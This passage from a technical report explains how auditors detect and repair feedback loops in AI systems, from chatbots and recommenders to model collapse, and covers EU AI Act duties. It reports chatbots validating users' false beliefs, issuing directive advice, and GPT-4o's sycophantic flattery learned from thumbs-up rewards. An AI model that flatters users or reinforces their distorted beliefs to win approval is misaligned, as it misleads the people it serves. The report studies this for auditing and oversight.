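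The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused outputs could explain this, but OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, so the new model may also have learned from the same faulty reward. Training GPT-5.5 once with the creature examples in the SFT data and once without them would show how much the reused outputs contributed.

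### Anthropic's study of harmful influence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Such distortion is hard to define, but examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, declaring that a partner is a bad person, or writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because the researchers usually couldn't see whether the user had come to harm.

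A language model graded each conversation on a scale from none to severe, and more than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, the most common severe grade was for potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations.

#### Ratings from users

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions all had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across different topics, so it wasn't just that people give higher ratings when they talk about relationships.

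Users rated conversations less positively when there were signs that the influence had led to an action or judgement they regretted. But when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, they still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know the belief was false.

These ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The comparison therefore can't show that the risky part of the conversation caused the thumbs-up. A user who wants reassurance may rate any friendly answer highly. Even so, the result gives auditors good reason to ask whether training on these ratings would make risky answers more common.

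#### Testing the preference model

Sharma and colleagues tested the next link directly, by checking whether a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would select answers that supported the distortion.

They first had a language model write 3,600 conversations that could invite such answers. Another model, told to be as validating and directive as possible, responded to these conversations, and they kept the 360 that most often produced such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each without those instructions, and a grader decided which ones supported the distortion.

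The test, called best-of-N sampling, takes N answers to a prompt, keeps the one the preference model scores highest, and checks whether the kept answers support the distortion more often than answers chosen at random. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, much as further training would, but without changing the chatbot.

The researchers compared the standard preference model with two artificial ones. Whenever possible, one chose an answer that supported the distortion and the other avoided such answers. These two models show how far the result could move in each direction. The table gives an idealised example in which half of all answers support the distortion.

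| What the preference model does | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always selects supporting answers | 50% | 75% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Slightly prefers them | 50% | 53% | 55% | 60% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always avoids them | 50% | 25% | 6% | Nearly 0% |

In the second row, supporting answers score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. With 360 prompts, chance would typically move the share by less than 3 points, so a test like this should detect even that slight preference at N = 32.

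The standard preference model did not clearly raise or lower the share of supporting answers, though it scored them higher in some cases. When a parent asked what to do about a toddler's tantrum, it gave 1.246 to an answer with firm instructions and 0.559 to one with similar advice that also deferred to the parent's judgement. The best-of-N test shows that these preferences roughly cancelled out across the whole set, but an auditor who saw only a few pairs like this might think the model strongly favoured supporting answers.

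However, the grader sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. Such random errors make a real preference harder to see. If the grader misclassified 20 per cent of each kind of answer, a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of 6.

#### What one biased link can establish

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to distort, but the preference model showed no clear preference for them. A feedback loop requires every link in its path to have an effect, so an auditor can't infer a loop from biased ratings alone.

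The standard model's training data was meant to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and these may have offset any preference for validation. In contrast, OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update with an added reward based directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

But the best-of-N result doesn't rule out a loop at Anthropic. The researchers used synthetic prompts, chosen because they tended to elicit the problem. A preference model could be neutral on these and biased in ordinary conversations. Training can also produce answers that never appear among 32 samples, and other rewards or SFT data could favour the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues point out that the preference model didn't reliably discourage the behaviour either, so it would offer little protection if another part of training encouraged it.

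An auditor could test the link more directly by training two preference models on the same data, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to only one. If best-of-N sampling selected more distorting answers with that model than with the other, the ratings would have biased the reward. Training a chatbot with each model would then show whether the bias also affected the chatbots' behaviour.

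#### Why the rising trend is hard to interpret

The rated conversations ran from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose during this period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A loop in which users reward a behaviour and each new model does more of it could produce this rise, but the rise alone is not enough to show that such a loop exists.

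Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause. It happened over several months, whereas a change caused only by a new model should appear more suddenly. Risky subjects such as relationships became more common, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings.

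Better models could even cause the rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with potential for distortion and 400 complaints about simple failures. If the complaints fall to 200 and nothing else changes, the share with potential for distortion rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent. An auditor can avoid this problem by randomly sampling all conversations, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a shorter time than rated ones.

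### What the auditor has to know first

Each of these checks depends on something the auditor must know or have saved before starting.

| Check | What it requires in advance |
|---|---|
| Count a marker across releases | A word or other feature to count, release dates and comparable samples of outputs |
| Find where the marker clusters | A record of the settings and instructions behind each response |
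| Compare reward scores for the same task | The marker, several saved outputs per task and access to each reward separately |
| Track the marker outside its segment | A suspected source, and outputs saved throughout training with and without it |
| Search the SFT data | The marker and a record of which examples earlier models wrote |
| Run a best-of-N test | A definition that a grader can apply, and prompts that produce both kinds of answer |
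| Repeat old comparisons | Fixed answer pairs, the original wording and the rules for selecting raters |
| Look for chatbot use by raters | Randomised positions and a log of each rater's choices and copying |

The hardest part is usually knowing what to look for. OpenAI checked for goblins because one researcher happened to notice them. An auditor without such a hint could compare the frequency of every word before and after a release, but should expect false alarms. If a test wrongly flags one word in 1,000, it will flag about 50 unchanged words out of 50,000. The auditor can reduce that number by repeating the test on a second sample and keeping only the words flagged both times.

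Searching for a list of words won't find a habit that has no fixed wording. For example, Claude can encourage a false belief by writing "CONFIRMED" or a calm paragraph of plausible detail. Sharma and colleagues had to define the behaviour, write instructions for a grader and check its grades against people's before they could count instances. Auditors still depend on people who read the conversations and on users who complain to find habits that nobody has thought to define.

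## Judging, repairing and rechecking a confirmed loop

An auditor who has confirmed a loop still has to decide whether it needs repair. Some loops are too weak to matter, and others help the system learn in useful ways. After a repair, the auditor also has to check that it worked, because a loop's effects can continue after their cause is removed.

### Deciding whether a loop matters

The auditor should use the feedback slope, β, to calculate a loop's eventual size at both ends of the interval around β. If the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9, for example, predictions will settle between 233 and 900 per cent above the baseline. When the range is that wide, it makes sense to limit the loop at once and measure it more precisely afterwards.

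How quickly each loop runs affects which one to repair first. Suppose one model updates its scores every day with a β of 0.2, and engineers retrain another once a year with a β of 0.8. The table shows how far each loop has raised predictions above the baseline.

| Time since the loop began | Daily loop, β = 0.2 | Yearly loop, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25% | 0% |
| One year, just after retraining | 25% | 80% |
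| Two years, just after retraining | 25% | 144% |
| Once settled | 25% | 400% |

The daily loop reaches nearly full size within a week, so it is already affecting people. The yearly loop will eventually be far larger, but engineers have until the next retraining to prevent it.

An average can hide how strongly a loop affects the people it reaches. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent across the treatment group, but only 18.5 per cent of that group received a reminder video. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93 per cent among people who saw one because of the experiment. This estimate assumes the experiment changed people's behaviour only by showing them a reminder.

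The auditor also has to ask whether the reinforced behaviour is wanted. When developers train a model on the outputs of its own that people prefer, the loop moves the model towards those preferences. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that such selection can also stop the model from degrading. The selection helps only if people's choices reflect what the developers want, which they didn't in the case of GPT-4o's flattery.

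A loop can succeed by one measure and fail by another. Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that the campaign corrected this. The loop improved the product if judged by how well the feed matched people's tastes, but it worked against the campaign's aim of getting people to sleep. An auditor should therefore ask the product's owners what the system is for, and measure that directly.

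### Choosing a repair

Each repair acts on a different part of the loop and has its own cost.

| Repair | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a feature | How the model responds to users' behaviour | Less accurate predictions |
| Lower the weight of a user signal | How strongly training rewards users' reactions | Less learning from what users want |
| Add random exposure | What people see and can react to | Some poor recommendations |
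| Filter returned outputs | Which data enter training | Some human data lost by mistake |
| Keep a reference dataset | How much data the model hasn't influenced | Collecting and renewing the data |
| Block a release | Whether a new model reaches users | Delayed improvements |

#### Removing a feature or lowering a weight

Removing a feature should stop any feedback that depends on it, but other features can take its place. Suppose a ranking model has a β of 0.5, of which 0.4 comes from click-through rate and 0.1 from time spent on the page. If engineers remove click-through rate and retrain, the model may rely more on time spent, and that feature's contribution could grow to 0.3. The loop would then raise predictions by 43 per cent instead of 100 per cent. No company appears to have published a test of β before and after removing a feature.

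The evidence on lowering the weight of a user signal is slightly better. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the version with a weight of 0.1 gained about 65 per cent fewer extra hearts than the one with a weight of 0.3, but its increase in responses containing "bye" was only about 38 per cent smaller. If these figures are typical, lowering the weight can remove much of the signal's benefit and leave most of the unwanted habit. However, Meta trained the versions separately rather than repairing a model that had already learned the habit. Changing what the reward counts, as Cursor did when it began to treat broken tool calls as failures, may work better than changing the signal's weight.

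#### Adding random exposure

Random exposure lets a recommender learn about items it would otherwise never show. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* reports live experiments on a large short-video platform in which exploration increased the range of content that could find an audience, and links this to a better long-term experience for users. This is the best evidence from a deployed system for any of these repairs, although the experiments measured content and engagement, not whether β fell.

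Randomness elsewhere in the system may not help. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) showed mathematically that random noise in users' interests doesn't prevent a recommender from narrowing to a few items. Occasionally resetting those interests did limit the loop, and simulations with four algorithms agreed with both results. A company can't reset what people like. It could clear their recorded histories instead, but the simulations didn't test that repair.

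Extra exposure can also start a new loop, because people's reactions to it become training data. The sleep-reminder campaign gave each user at most one boosted video, in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The platform chose the boosted videos deliberately, so the campaign did not test random exposure. But it shows that engineers should decide in advance whether reactions to a repair will enter the training data.

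#### Blocking a release

Blocking a release prevents a faulty model from influencing users, but it doesn't remove the fault from the data or the reward. The previous model stays in use and keeps collecting users' reactions. If that model has the same loop, a one-month delay gives the loop another month of data. No published study appears to have measured whether blocking a release weakened a loop.

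### Mixing human data with model-made data

Much of the research on filters and reference datasets concerns model collapse, the decline in quality that occurs when developers repeatedly train new versions of a generative model on the outputs of earlier versions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares several ways of choosing training data for simple linear models.

The results are easiest to follow if each "model" is the average of its training data. The first model learns from one batch of human data and has an expected squared error of 1. Later models learn from the following data, in batches with the same size and random spread.

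| Training data | Error of the 10th model | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| One batch from the latest model | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's outputs, with one more batch each round | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original human data and one batch from every earlier model | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| A new batch of human data each round, with all old batches kept | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the first row, every round adds a full unit of error. In the second, the larger samples reduce the error added in round *n* to 1/*n*, but the total still grows without limit. In the third, keeping the old data reduces the added error to 1/*n*², and the total never exceeds about 1.64. A larger volume of generated data therefore can't undo the damage done by discarding the human data.

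The third row also explains part of a dispute about how serious model collapse is. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as error that grows without limit, which doesn't happen in this row. *Position* (2025), which argues that people often misunderstand the term, points out that the share of human data can fall towards zero while the error stays bounded. But the hundredth model in the row is worse than the first, and far worse than one trained on the same amount of human data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that keeping all the data can't improve performance from one round to the next. An auditor should therefore ask whether the model is getting worse and how much better it would have been with human data.

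#### How much human data is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether a small share of real data is enough to keep learning stable. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* cites studies in which even a small reserve of real data stabilised learning. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares are not enough and that the amount needed is greater than earlier work implied. The more hopeful results may depend on favourable conditions. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) notes that one of the main proofs of stability applies only if the first model is already close to the truth and the share of real data is large enough.

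No single percentage of real data will suit every system, so the auditor has to test each one. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) offers a design to copy. The researchers retrained a small language model on radiology reports over four generations, with real reports making up 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the data. They kept the total at 5,000 reports so that differences between the models would come from the mixture and not the amount of data. The real reports came from an existing collection, so the design tests the value of keeping old human text, but a chatbot also needs text about recent events.

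When a loop runs through users, data from people can also carry the model's influence. The most useful data therefore come from cases the model hasn't affected, such as the independent house valuations described earlier. If the loop is linear and such cases make up a share *m* of the training data, the slope falls from β to (1 − *m*)β. With a β of 0.8, making a quarter of the data independent lowers the slope to 0.6, and predictions settle at 2.5 times the baseline instead of five times. This calculation assumes that the independent cases resemble the others, which they may not if they come from unusual users.

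#### Filtering

Developers could instead try to remove the model's outputs. Suppose 200,000 of a million documents came from a chatbot, and a filter catches 85 per cent of those but also removes 5 per cent of the human documents. It would discard 170,000 chatbot documents and 40,000 human ones, and about 4 per cent of the remaining documents would be from the chatbot.

Real filters may do much worse on text without a watermark. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* calls reliable detection of generated text an open problem, but cites evidence that detection can greatly reduce collapse when it works. Developers can also filter for quality, for example by scoring each output with another model or removing the most predictable outputs. According to *From Collapse to Improvement*, nobody has yet evaluated such filters thoroughly. An auditor should check that a quality filter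 isn't discarding unusual human writing, since that would narrow the data further.

### Checking that the repair worked

After a repair, the auditor should repeat the test that found the loop, with the same measure and at least as many cases. Suppose the estimate of β falls from 0.20 to 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03 each time. The fall is about 2.4 times its own standard error, so the loop has probably weakened. But the new interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero, so the loop is still there.

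Training data logged before a repair can hide the repair's effect, just as old logs delay the results of a split-training experiment. The auditor can wait for that data to drop out of training, or ask for a test model trained only on data logged after the repair.

The sleep-reminder experiment shows that a recheck can miss a lasting effect if it uses the wrong measure. After the platform ended the boost, total use of the app stayed about 0.8 to 1 per cent above the control group's for six weeks, then became indistinguishable from it. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week, so an auditor who looked only at total use that week would have concluded that the effect was over.

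Tracking only the promoted content would also have been misleading. Compared with the control group, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was 1.5 per cent higher during the campaign and 0.6 per cent higher over the next eight weeks. Over those eight weeks, the share for games was 3.9 per cent higher and the share for books 2.4 per cent lower. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) recommends judging recommenders both over time and at the end of the study period, since a single final measurement can hide the changes that led to it.

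A repair to the live model won't necessarily reach models already in training. OpenAI, for example, had begun training GPT-5.5 before it traced the goblin habit. When an auditor finds a fault, it makes sense to:

1. Use data lineage to list every dataset, reward model and checkpoint that depends on the faulty data or reward, including unreleased ones.
2. Pause any job that would add to the list.
3. Run the original test on each affected model, where possible.
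4. Retrain the models that fail from a checkpoint that predates the fault.
5. Test the replacements before release and again after users have reacted to them.

The last step is necessary because a model can pass tests on fixed inputs and still start a loop once people use it.

### What an audit report should contain

A second team should be able to repeat both the calculation and the experiment. Repeating the calculation on saved data can reveal an error in the analysis. Repeating the experiment on the live system can show whether the loop still exists, but a different result may only mean that the system has changed.

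| Part of the report | What another team needs |
|---|---|
| System | Product, model versions, dates and retraining schedule |
| Map | The graph of the loop, with assumed arrows marked and known gaps listed |
| Test | What was randomised, how, for whom and for how long |
| Data | Exposure log fields, exclusions and the share of records that failed to join |
| Analysis | Code, settings and any changes to the original plan |
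| Result | β with its time step and interval, or the largest β the test could have missed |
| Other explanations | What else could have caused the pattern, and how the auditor checked |
| Importance | Who is affected, how strongly, and whether the behaviour is wanted |
| Repair | What changed, when, which models it covered and what the recheck found |
| Access | What the company withheld, and where it has saved the data and models |

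The main finding should be specific enough for another team to prove wrong. An example is that raising a search result's score by one unit raised its next-day score by 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.26, in a test on 100,000 results. A statement such as "the system shows signs of feedback" is too vague to check.

If the logs are too sensitive to publish, the second team may need access to them inside the company, but the public report can still include the test design, the code and totals for each group.

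### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a rule specifically for feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 15(4), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of these systems must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" any risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and make sure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures".

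The rule sets no limit on β and doesn't require a particular test. It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". A model that updates itself from each day's data clearly qualifies, but a provider might argue that a model its engineers retrain and release once a year does not. A fixed model whose inputs change with users' behaviour probably falls outside the rule, but another part of Article 15(4) could still cover it. That part requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people.

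The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| Kind of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

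Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally continue without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as such a change. The Commission can also limit the duty for some products if existing safety laws give equal protection.

The amendment does help auditors in one way, by letting companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. An auditor could use such data to check whether a loop affects some groups more than others. Strict safeguards apply, and the provision creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

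#### Systems the duty probably leaves out

Most of the systems in the audits described earlier are probably not high-risk under the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. None of them covers web search, advertising or chatbots in general.

Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its technology. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that tools that rank job candidates and systems that decide which users see a job advert both count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* places age or gender classification for advertising outside the high-risk area for biometrics. The duty therefore probably doesn't apply to an ordinary shopping advert, a general chatbot or a coding assistant,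 but it probably does apply to a chatbot that screens job applicants.

Very large platforms and search engines have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess risks, reduce them and undergo audits. The 2026 amendment makes those procedures the starting point for assessing AI built into such services. They might identify a feedback loop in a major search engine, but that doesn't extend Article 15(4) to ordinary search.

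#### No standard test yet

Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards can presume that they meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked two European standards bodies for a robustness standard by 31 August 2025. The standard was to cover everything in Article 15(4) and include test methods where applicable.

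The robustness standard is far behind schedule. The project page from DIN, the German standards institute, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists a published standard on quality management and others in development on logging, bias and AI testing. The logging standard might help auditors reconstruct what a system did. A draft standard on bias came out in November 2026, but the abstract of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* mentions only bias from data and algorithms.

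Even a standard on robustness might not include a suitable test for feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a change in the data a model receives. A hospital's new X-ray machine can also cause such a shift. Testing a model on altered images can measure how well it handles images from the new machine, but can't reveal whether the model's own outputs are changing its data. That requires a test that changes the outputs and tracks the data the model later receives, and no published standard appears to specify one.
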